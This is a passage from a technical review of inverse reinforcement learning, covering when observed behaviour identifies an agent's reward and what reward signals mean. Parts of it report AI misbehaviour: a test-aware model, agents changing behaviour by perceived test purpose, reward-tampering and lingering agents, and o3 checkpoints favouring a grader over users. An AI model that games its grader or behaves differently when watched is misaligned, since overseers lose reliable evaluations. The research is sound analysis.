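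Even if the intended pair had a short program, simplicity would not distinguish it from its negative, because adding two minus signs to a program for $(p,R)$ gives a program for $(-p,-R)$. These comparisons hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and the constant may not be negligible. Under a prior that halves the probability of a pair for every extra bit, a difference of ten bits makes one pair 1,024 times as probable as the other. But the language could favour either pair. For example, in a language designed for minimising costs, the program for the player who wants to win might be the one that needs the minus signs.

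An agent that acts on the wrong pair can lose a lot of reward. In the dishes example, every step earns 1 under exactly one of "dishes" and "idling", so the returns of any policy under the two rewards add up to 10. If the robot can't tell which reward is right, it will fall at least 5 short of the best possible return under one of them, whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, in general, whatever an agent does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

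### What breaks the tie

People routinely attribute wishes and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some "normative assumptions", beyond a preference for simplicity, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Even a modest assumption can help us work out what someone wants. Suppose the chess player makes better moves when she has more time on the clock. If we assume that extra thinking time generally helps people get what they want, then she probably wants to win, because if she wanted to lose, the extra time would be hindering her.

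Facts about human error help in the same way. If players miss long combinations more often than short ones, an observer can explain her loss without supposing that she wanted to lose. However, counting a missed combination as an error already assumes that the player was trying to win. Her own testimony has the same weakness. If she groans and says she should have seen it coming, we normally take this as evidence of regret, but a player who liked to make deliberate losses look real might do the same.

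So even on this reply, the observer needs something that behaviour can't supply, though it need not be large or hard to find. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough and that data will settle the rest. But people's judgements about rationality vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

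One could try to avoid such judgements by treating apparent mistakes as the best use of limited computing power. The chess player would then count as rational given how far ahead she can look. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard in practice. They add that a version which treats human biases as optimal in our ancestors' environment wrongly assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

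### Learning the bias along with the reward

In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman proposed a method that allows for a few specific errors and infers which of them a person makes. Their models cover false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which people give the immediate future disproportionate weight. In one example, someone sets out towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in, although another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to the closer branch, so she more likely preferred the café and gave in to temptation. An observer who assumed nearly optimal choices would have to attribute the longer walk to chance. Evans and colleagues also showed such choices to human subjects, who likewise explained them by systematic errors and appeared to take those errors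 into account when judging what the person preferred.

In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a more ambitious idea, learning the planner itself with a neural network. Their demonstrators were simulated agents with various biases, including short-sightedness, moving around small grid worlds. The learner needed an extra assumption to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and Shah's team tried two. In one version, the learner already knew the rewards for some of the tasks, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the rewards for the others. In the other, it started with a nearly optimal planner and adjusted the planner and the reward together, assuming the demonstrator was not too far from rational.

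Learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias did. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a less wrong one to smaller errors. They also argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate.

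### How wrong a behavioural model can be

Let $f$ be the function that turns the demonstrator's reward into her policy, and let $\hat f$ be the function the observer assumes. She has reward $R$, so the observer sees $f(R)$ and looks for a reward $\hat R$ that explains it:

$$\hat f(\hat R) = f(R).$$

Skalse and Abate call the assumed model robust if every $\hat R$ that solves this equation is equivalent to the true $R$. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and their stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

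They prove that, under either standard, the observer's mistake is harmless only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the assumed kind of agent would behave with some equivalent reward. For the three standard models, this gives the following:

| Assumed model | Demonstrators from whom it still recovers the optimal policies | Errors after which it still recovers the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None but a perfect one | None |
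| Softmax | Anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum entropy | Anyone who acts like a maximum entropy agent with a different reward that has the same optimal policies | A wrong weight on randomness |

The softmax model therefore still lets an observer identify the better action when a robot picks it 90 per cent of the time in every room, regardless of what is at stake. With a temperature of 1, the observer infers that the better action is worth more by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in both rooms. If the true differences are 1 in the hall and 0.01 in the kitchen, the observer is wrong about how much the choice matters in each room.

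The softmax model cannot handle systematic mistakes. Suppose the chess player falls for the same trap in 8 games out of 10. Taking the bait is then her most frequent move in that position, so an observer who assumes softmax choices will infer that she values taking it more than avoiding it, by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. Seeing more of her games will only make the observer more confident.

Under any of the three models, assuming a slightly wrong discount factor can lead the observer to the wrong reward. In the dishes example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. A reward of 0 for waiting, 179 for clearing, −21 for washing and −200 for leaving then fits the robot's behaviour perfectly. At 0.89, clearing and washing are each worth 1 more than the alternative, just as they are under "dishes". At 0.9, waiting and leaving are each worth 1 more. A robot that planned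 with this reward and the true discount factor would therefore wait in the hall forever.

These rewards are a shaped version of "dishes", with a potential of 200 in the kitchen. Shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was designed for. An error of 0.01 in that factor leaves a penalty of $0.01 \times 200 = 2$ for every step that ends in the kitchen, which outweighs the reward of 1 for doing the work. A potential below 100 would not have reversed the robot's behaviour. The robot would also have behaved correctly if it had planned with a discount factor of 0.89, because the two errors would have cancelled out.

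Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem, because redistribution preserves an action's average reward only at the probabilities it was designed for. An observer who overestimates how often clearing the dishes succeeds can go wrong just as if the robot's wheels had worn down since the reward was inferred. Skalse and Abate prove that these failures affect any behavioural model whose predictions don't change under shaping or redistribution, which includes nearly all plausible ones. Their criterion doesn't measure the size of an error, so it treats two rewards with different optimal policies as different even if following the wrong policy would lose very little reward.

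### People who change their minds

Discounting causes trouble even when the observer knows exactly how the demonstrator discounts. Exponential discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^t$, is the only kind under which a person never changes her mind just because time has passed. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, describes people better.

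Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the problem with an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0 at any point. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ before she joins, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she would rather go home. What she does depends on her character as well as her discounting. She might join and then go home, foresee this and never join, or stick to her original plan. The observer needs a different behavioural model for each case.

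Suppose the observer correctly assumes that she doesn't foresee her change of mind, and that her choices follow a softmax rule. Compare the gym reward with one where she enjoys joining for its own sake:

| Reward | Joining | Exercising | Benefits | Advantage of joining over going home | Advantage of exercising over going home, once she has joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to get fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
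| Likes signing up | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last two columns determine her behaviour, so it is the same under both rewards. But judged from the start, the best plan is to join and exercise under the first reward, and to join and go home under the second. A friend who wanted to help her couldn't tell from her behaviour whether to encourage her to exercise. This couldn't happen with exponential discounting, because any two rewards that produce the same softmax behaviour also have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that for other kinds of discounting, IRL generally can't recover enough about the reward to identify the right policy.

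### Mistaking means for ends

A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. If she dislikes it, an assistant that assumes she likes it will cook her more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends in this way can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

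In their example, an agent starts in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of moving it to an intermediate state with reward −1. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward $M$ and sends it straight back to the common state. The agent aims to maximise its average reward per step. Let $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and suppose the learner gets every reward right except the intermediate state's, which it learns as 1 instead of −1.

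| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

On a scale that runs up to 100, an error of 2 can make the agent stay in the intermediate state, one step short of the goal. No policy has a lower average true reward. The goal's reward is a hundred times the intermediate state's learned reward, but after each visit to the goal the agent spends about a hundred steps trying to leave the common state.

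The error is also of a likely kind. Under the best policy, the intermediate state has a high value, about 97 more than the common state, because the goal comes next. Marklund and colleagues consider a learned reward that mixes the true reward $r$ with this value $V$:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V.$$

With the numbers above, the agent stays in the intermediate state once $\beta$ exceeds about 2 per cent. However small a fixed $\beta$ is, the agent provably stays there if the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to revisit.

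Learning from comparisons can produce this mixture. Suppose someone compares two one-step recordings that begin in the same state and end in different ones, and prefers the one that leaves the agent with better prospects. The learning algorithm models her preference as depending only on the rewards in the recordings, so it assigns a higher reward to the final state she prefers. If there are enough such comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Shaping also rewards an agent for reaching valuable states, but it subtracts that reward when the agent leaves them. The learned reward gives the agent the value of its state at every step without subtracting it later.

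People sometimes judge how good an action is compared with the best one available. A learner that treats these judgements as rewards will still find an optimal policy if the judgements are exact. But Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that approximate judgements led to poor behaviour in a set of tasks with a fixed end.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. One trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to success. Reaching the key would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

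Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example, and they expect the exact mixture of reward and value to be rare in practice. They think the danger is greatest when the agent can't return to the goal often but can easily linger at a valuable step on the way that gives no reward. Therapy is like this, because a patient who recovers stops coming. An AI therapist that learned to value each small sign of progress might keep a patient showing such signs indefinitely without recovering.

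### Demonstrators who know that someone is watching

In cooperative IRL, the person changes her behaviour because she wants the robot to learn from it. Other demonstrators may change theirs to make a good impression. Suppose a household employs a cleaner and watches him through a camera. He may enjoy the work, with the action values of "dishes", or he may prefer to idle. He always works when he thinks someone is watching, whether or not he enjoys it. Otherwise, he follows the softmax rule and works 73 per cent of the time if he enjoys it and 27 per cent if he doesn't.

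If he thinks someone is watching with probability 0.9 at each step, the chance that he works is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.73 = 0.973$ if he enjoys it and $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.27 = 0.927$ if he doesn't. If the odds that he enjoys it start even, ten steps of uninterrupted work raise them to only about 1.6 to 1. An observer who forgot about the camera would put them at 22,000 to 1.

The observer usually won't know how suspicious the cleaner is. A cleaner who works 97.3 per cent of the time might enjoy the work and feel watched 90 per cent of the time, or hate it and feel watched 96 per cent of the time. More footage from the same camera can't distinguish these two explanations, because the cleaner's belief about the observer is part of his planner.

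AI models can also suspect that they are being watched. In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But considering the possibility need not change what a model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling an AI agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate on safety tests, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions, so an observer would need to know what the agent believed the test was measuring, as well as whether it suspected a test.

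## Which extra data and assumptions narrow the ambiguity

An observer who knows how an agent plans can narrow down the agent's reward by watching it in more than one environment, or by ruling out some kinds of reward from the start. Neither is enough when the observer doesn't know how the agent plans, so these methods assume that knowledge.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity they can't. They assume that the agent acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state. Two such rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity "representational" and consider it superficial, like the choice between dollars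 and cents. They remove it by rescaling every reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. All other ambiguity is "experimental", meaning that behaviour in the environments tried so far is consistent with both rewards, but another environment could distinguish them.

In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at $y$ and pass through $y$ whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. If $x$ is now 11 steps away and $y$ only 4, an agent that goes to $y$ must value it.

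If the observer can build any environment at all, a few experiments are enough:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state, so that its choice shows which one has the higher reward. Pair up the winners and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise, with no way back. Narrow down by repeated halving the $\alpha$ at which it is indifferent. The reward of the state is then $1-\alpha$.

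The second step measures utility as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, except that a single environment can offer the gamble in every state at once. For 1,000 states and an error of at most 0.001, about 30 environments are enough: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 10 for the gambles. The number grows with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. However, no experiment can rule out a constant reward, because every policy is optimal under it.

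Most observers have less control than this. For them, Amin and Singh measure ambiguity by the volume of the set of rewards that fit all the behaviour so far. Their greedy method picks the environment that will remove the most volume even if the agent's behaviour there is as uninformative as possible. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid where the observer could only place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They measured error as the largest mistake in any cell's estimated reward. The error was above 5 with the best single maze. After 25 mazes, it was 0.97 for the better of two random ways of choosing them and 0.27 for the greedy method. Missing one of the small rewards would give an error of 1, so only the greedy method estimated them with any accuracy.

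### A second house

Noisy agents also reveal the scale of the reward, if the observer knows the temperature. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant from the behavior of two maximum entropy agents that have the same reward but act in sufficiently different environments. In a single environment, the observer can choose the value $v(s)$ of each state freely, and each choice of values implies a reward for every action. With two environments, the rewards implied by the two sets of values have to agree.

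For the dish robot, take the original house and the rearranged one, where clearing the dishes leaves the robot in the hall. Suppose the robot clears 73 per cent of the time in both. In the rearranged house, clearing and waiting lead to the same place, so the choice depends only on the immediate rewards:

$$r(\text{clear}) - r(\text{wait}) = \ln\frac{0.731}{0.269} = 1.$$

In the original house, the same log-odds also include what comes afterwards:

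$$1 = r(\text{clear}) - r(\text{wait}) + 0.9\,[v(\text{kitchen}) - v(\text{hall})].$$

Together, these equations imply that $v(\text{kitchen}) = v(\text{hall})$. One number remains free, and changing it adds the same constant to every reward. The equations allow both "dishes" and "running costs" but rule out the shaped reward, under which the robot would clear only 3 per cent of the time in the rearranged house.

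The two houses together give four equations, one for each action, in four unknown values. Three fix everything except the constant, and the fourth serves as a check. If the fourth doesn't hold, no single reward fits both records, so either the robot's reward changed between the houses or the behavioural model is wrong.

A slight difference between the houses is enough in theory but of little use in practice. Suppose the second house is the same as the original, but the robot's wheels are worn, so clearing succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. Under "dishes", the robot still clears and washes 73 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward, it clears 70 per cent of the time and washes 79 per cent. An observer would need hundreds of steps to tell these apart, and a small error in the assumed transition probabilities could hide the difference.

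Changing the discount factor can also narrow the ambiguity, even in the same house. If the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the robot still clears 73 per cent of the time under "dishes". Under the shaped reward, the kitchen is worth 5 more than the hall, so clearing is now worth $-3.5 + 0.5 \times 5 = -1$ relative to waiting. The robot then clears only 27 per cent of the time. An engineer can set a robot's discount factor, but to do the same with people, one would have to find two who want the same things but differ in patience, and know how patient each of them is.

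The result for two houses assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping doesn't change the agent's behavior in any house, so observing more houses can't rule it out. Observing the agent under a different discount factor still could rule it out.

### Several experts

How different is "sufficiently different"? Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the transition matrices for action $a$ in the two environments, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ the discount factors and $|S|$ the number of states. The two agents' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if

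$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. For the original and rearranged houses, it is 3, as required. The test extends to any number of agents. Small errors in the transition matrices can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a safety margin for matrices estimated from data.

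Randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions met the rank condition in all 100 trials, each reaching the required rank of 35. Many realistic environments fail it because part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that the agent can't influence. Suppose the household gets an extra reward of 5 on rainy days whatever the robot does. The bonus never affects the robot's choices because the robot can't make it rain, and Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of agents in different climates wouldn't reveal it.

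Rolland and colleagues also tested a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. With 400 states, the rank needed was 799, but two firms facing different amounts of fluctuation gave only 552. The reward became identifiable once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. This assumption also fixed the additive constant, because no combination of the three adds the same amount in every state. However, the method works only if the true reward has that form.

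### Tasks with a deadline

Even a single environment can be enough if the task has a known end. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study maximum entropy agents whose actions have deterministic outcomes, in tasks that last a fixed number of steps and give the same reward for an action at every step. The fixed length helps because the agent's choice on the last step depends only on the immediate reward.

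Suppose the dish robot starts in the hall, has two steps and gets nothing afterwards. On the last step, only immediate rewards count, so in the hall the robot would clear 73 per cent of the time under "dishes" and 3 per cent under the shaped reward. From its last choices, the observer can work out the difference in reward between the two actions in each room. On the first step, the log-odds of clearing also include 0.9 times the difference between the value of a last step in the kitchen and one in the hall. The observer can subtract the immediate part, which is already known, and use the remainder to compare the rewards in the two rooms. Only a constant added to every reward remains undetermined.

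This works because the robot can reach its last step in either room. If every action made it change rooms, adding 0.9 to every reward in the hall and subtracting 1 from every reward in the kitchen would not change its choices. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel over each round trip from the hall, and they add the same amount to every trajectory from a given start.

Kim and colleagues consider environments where the agent can get from any state and action to any other. They prove that, given enough steps, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. An action that leaves the agent where it is makes a loop of length 1, so one such action is enough. They advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay in place.

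The rule can fail when outcomes are random. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the others, the agent can't make it more likely, so it acts as if all states were worth the same. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random environments in which the agent has enough different actions to control where it goes. But the observer needs many recordings of the whole task, because the agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches.

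### Rewards that depend only on the state

Assuming that the reward depends only on the agent's state, and not on its action, also narrows the ambiguity. Justin Fu and colleagues used this assumption in 2018. Cao and colleagues find that Fu's team did not say precisely which choices the agent must have, and they supply an exact condition. Two states are linked if the agent can choose between them from some common state. When each action has only one possible outcome, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states.

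The dish robot's house meets this condition, since the robot can choose between the hall and the kitchen from either room. Under the assumption, the log-odds of 1 for clearing must come entirely from the higher value of being in the kitchen. The two rooms then differ in value by $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, and in reward by the same amount. The observer concludes that the household wants the robot in the kitchen and doesn't care whether it does the dishes.

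Behaviour can sometimes refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the room. If the robot cleared 73 per cent of the time but washed only 60 per cent, no such reward would fit, because the same difference in value would have to explain both choices. But the actual record, with 73 per cent in both rooms, fits such a reward perfectly, even though the true reward is for doing the dishes.

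### Fixing the reward of one action

The economists' normalisation, which fixes the reward of one reference action in each state, gives as many equations as there are free values, so exactly one reward remains. Which one remains depends on the reference action. All three rewards below fit the robot's behaviour in the original house exactly:

| Assumption | Wait | Clear | Wash | Leave | Predicted clearing in the rearranged house |
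|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting and leaving earn 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Clearing and leaving earn 0 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 63% |
| Only the room matters, and the hall earns 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 50% |

The top row is correct only because the household assigns 0 to waiting and leaving. If the true reward were "running costs", the same convention would still return "dishes", which would give correct predictions for the rearranged house but wrong advice about the off switch.

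Other conventions have the same limitation. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to select a unique reward, and prove how quickly their estimate converges to that reward as the data grow. They say the rule selects one representative of the rewards compatible with the behavior and does not remove the ambiguity. The estimate can therefore become very precise without getting closer to the true reward.

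An observer can replace a convention with evidence by measuring the quantity that the convention fixes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* lets the observer fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, and take that average from a separate dataset in which rewards are visible. If measurements showed that waiting and leaving each earn −2, the robot's behaviour would imply −1 for clearing and washing. Together, the few observed rewards and the record of behaviour identify "running costs" completely, including the constant.

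### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer can keep every reward function that fits the robot's behaviour and find the range of predictions they give. Suppose the only other thing we know is that no two of the robot's rewards differ by more than 2. Among the reward functions that fit its behaviour in the original house, the advantage of clearing over waiting then lies between −0.42 and 1.47, so the robot should clear between 40 and 81 per cent of the time in the rearranged house. This range contains the true figure of 73 per cent, but its width shows how little the old data narrow the prediction for the new house. Without the limit on reward differences, the range would run from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent.

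Some questions have the same answer under every reward in the set. Under "dishes", a robot that starts in the hall earns 10 by clearing and then washing forever, and 0 by waiting forever. Under the log-probability reward, it earns −3.13 and −13.13, so the difference is again 10. *Efficient Inference* proves that the difference between any two policies is the same under every reward in the set, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. One can also predict what a softmax agent would do after losing some of its options. An online shop could use this to estimate how its customers would respond if it withdrew a product and nothing else changed.

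When the transition probabilities change, the rewards that fit the observed agents may or may not all lead to optimal behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that, for maximum entropy agents, they all do if and only if observing another agent in the new environment would not narrow the set of rewards any further. They tested this on a grid with 400 states, in which wind could push the agent an extra step. The reward is never identifiable there because the agent can't affect the wind, but after observing four agents under different wind patterns, they could train an optimal agent for a new pattern. Similarly, data on the two firms left much of the reward undetermined but were enough to predict the behaviour of a third firm whose productivity fluctuated far more.

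If the condition fails, some reward in the set leads to suboptimal behaviour in the new environment. The condition doesn't measure the loss, which could be tiny.

### Language models as demonstrators

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies IRL to language models to infer the reward functions that implicitly guide their output. It describes Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method. Identifiability results limit what such an inference can show.

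When a model answers a prompt, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one), so the outcome of each action is certain. Kim and colleagues prove that in such environments, the behaviour of a maximum entropy agent determines the total reward of every trajectory from a given start, up to a constant. An observer who treats the model as such an agent can therefore score whole answers to a prompt, up to an unknown offset for that prompt, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

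The observer can't work out how the total reward divides among the tokens. The model's probabilities would be the same whether a refusal earned its reward at the first word or the last. A deadline doesn't help, because the text never returns to an earlier state and its length already shows how many steps have passed. More prompts don't help either, because a new prompt changes the starting point but not what follows each token. But if the model is an agent with tools, an experimenter can change what the tools return, which is closer to moving the robot to a second house.

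Even the score of a whole answer depends on the behavioural model. Suppose training raises the probability of a cautious answer from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the probability of a confident one from 0.8 to 0.6. If we treat the trained model as a maximum entropy agent at temperature 1, the confident answer is worth $\ln(0.6/0.3)$, or 0.69, more than the cautious one. But if training penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, as RLHF usually does, we should compare each probability with its starting value. With a penalty strength of 1, the cautious answer scores $\ln 3$, or 1.10, and the confident one $\ln 0.75$, or −0.29, so the cautious answer is worth 1.39 more. To calculate these scores, an auditor needs the starting model's probabilities as well as the trained model's.

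## Treating the reward signal as evidence about a utility

An observer of behaviour has to infer the reward behind a choice, whereas a learner with a reward signal receives a number directly. Researchers disagree about what that number is. Suppose the camera above the sink outputs 1 just after the dish robot has washed a plate. If the signal is the robot's objective, the robot has obtained some of what it is after and will act to obtain more. If the signal is evidence about an objective, the robot has learned something about what the household values. If the signal is a training force, it has made the robot more likely to wash a plate next time, but it doesn't describe what is good.

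### Reward as the objective

Most reinforcement learning makes the reward signal the agent's objective, and the case for doing so is largely practical. Everitt and Hutter point out that the person in charge only has to give reward in proportion to how satisfied she is. Writing down a utility function would be much harder, particularly for a vague aim such as making people happy. A utility function also has to take the agent's own representation of the world as input, which designers may be unable to read if it is inside a neural network.

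The main objection is that an agent with this objective has no reason to care what produces the signal. A sufficiently capable chess program that receives 1 for each win would do better by making its sensor report 1 permanently. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) raises a similar objection to the theory that people pursue the reward signals in their own brains. If that theory were true, science and love would matter only as ways of triggering the signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them. Yet people regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem, and on reflection they can resist it.

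### Reward as evidence

In value learning, which Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, the designer has to specify what counts as evidence about the utility, but not the utility itself. Everitt and Hutter use the reward signal as this evidence. They hope to keep the easy control of ordinary reinforcement learning while giving the agent an objective that concerns the world rather than the sensor.

The best argument for this reading is that people seem to treat their own rewards this way. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, give the example of someone who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how good they are. He raises it again when someone tells him that they are very healthy, although this news triggers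 no reward signal. Finally, he reflects that he is automatically averse to putting insects in his mouth, so he would have felt disgust whatever his values were. The disgust is therefore weak evidence, and he partly reverses the reduction he made because of it.

The last step is what statisticians call explaining away, where knowing one cause of an observation makes another cause less likely. He has reason to discount the disgust if it is evidence about something else, but he would have none if avoiding disgust were his whole objective. De Font-Reaulx compares reward to perception, where a signal from the retina is evidence of an object's distance, and we can disregard an optical illusion once we know its source.

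The rewards of Everitt and Hutter's agent are produced by a principal's utility, but a person has no principal, which raises the question of what her reward signals are evidence of. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell answer that a person's values exist to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly describes her reward signals. They accept that there might be no such description.

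One commenter raised the case of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it, and then find it rewarding. Either their values changed, or they valued a healthy salt balance all along. Wentworth replied that the more compact description is the right one. This relies heavily on simplicity, but Armstrong and Mindermann had found that simplicity could not pick out a person's reward from her behaviour. Steven Byrnes objected that some people say a drug is hacking their reward system, while others just say they like it. The signal may be the same in both cases, so something besides the signal must determine whether it counts as evidence or as interference.

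### Reward as a training force

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is neither the goal of a trained agent nor a measure of how good an outcome is. His essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network directly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sets out the standard formula for a language model that gives response $y$ to prompt $x$:

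$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward. Moving the parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ makes the response more likely, and the reward only sets how far to move them. The network does not need to receive the reward as an input.

The formula also shows that this kind of training ignores information that a learner could have used as evidence. Add a constant $c$ to every reward, and the expected update changes by

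$$c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A model that gets 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones therefore receives the same average update as a model that gets −1 and −2. A learner that treated the rewards as measurements of utility would infer from the second pair that even its good answers were harmful. The training procedure also runs when the rewards are random and unrelated to correctness, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses such training to study what language models can do. If the reward is independent of the response, the expected update is zero, though any batch of responses will still change the parameters.

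In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The robot's computations at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to want it pressed. Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as a tidy room. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about many other things.

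In the comments, Paul Christiano objected that rewards in practice never match the task perfectly. He argued that if an agent understands its situation well, doing whatever it expects will be rewarded will earn slightly more reward than doing the task, so training will tend to favour that policy. Byrnes was more sympathetic but would have softened the claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

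Recent evidence supports Christiano. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports tests on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents to make them believe that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The checkpoints often followed the grader's preferences, and did so more as training went on. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 per cent.

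This counts against Turner's prediction about what trained agents will want, although he had said that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained language model. It is consistent with his account of the mechanism, since a process that only strengthens some computations can strengthen those that predict the grader. His account also doesn't rule out treating reward as evidence in an agent whose program explicitly infers a utility, but it does mean that a designer can't expect ordinary training to produce that inference.

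### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter call their agent a value reinforcement learner. It has two sets of beliefs. The first consists of predictions: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor then outputs $r$. The second is about the utility, and starts from a prior $C(u)$ over the candidates. When the sensor is sound, the reward equals $u(s)$, and the posterior is

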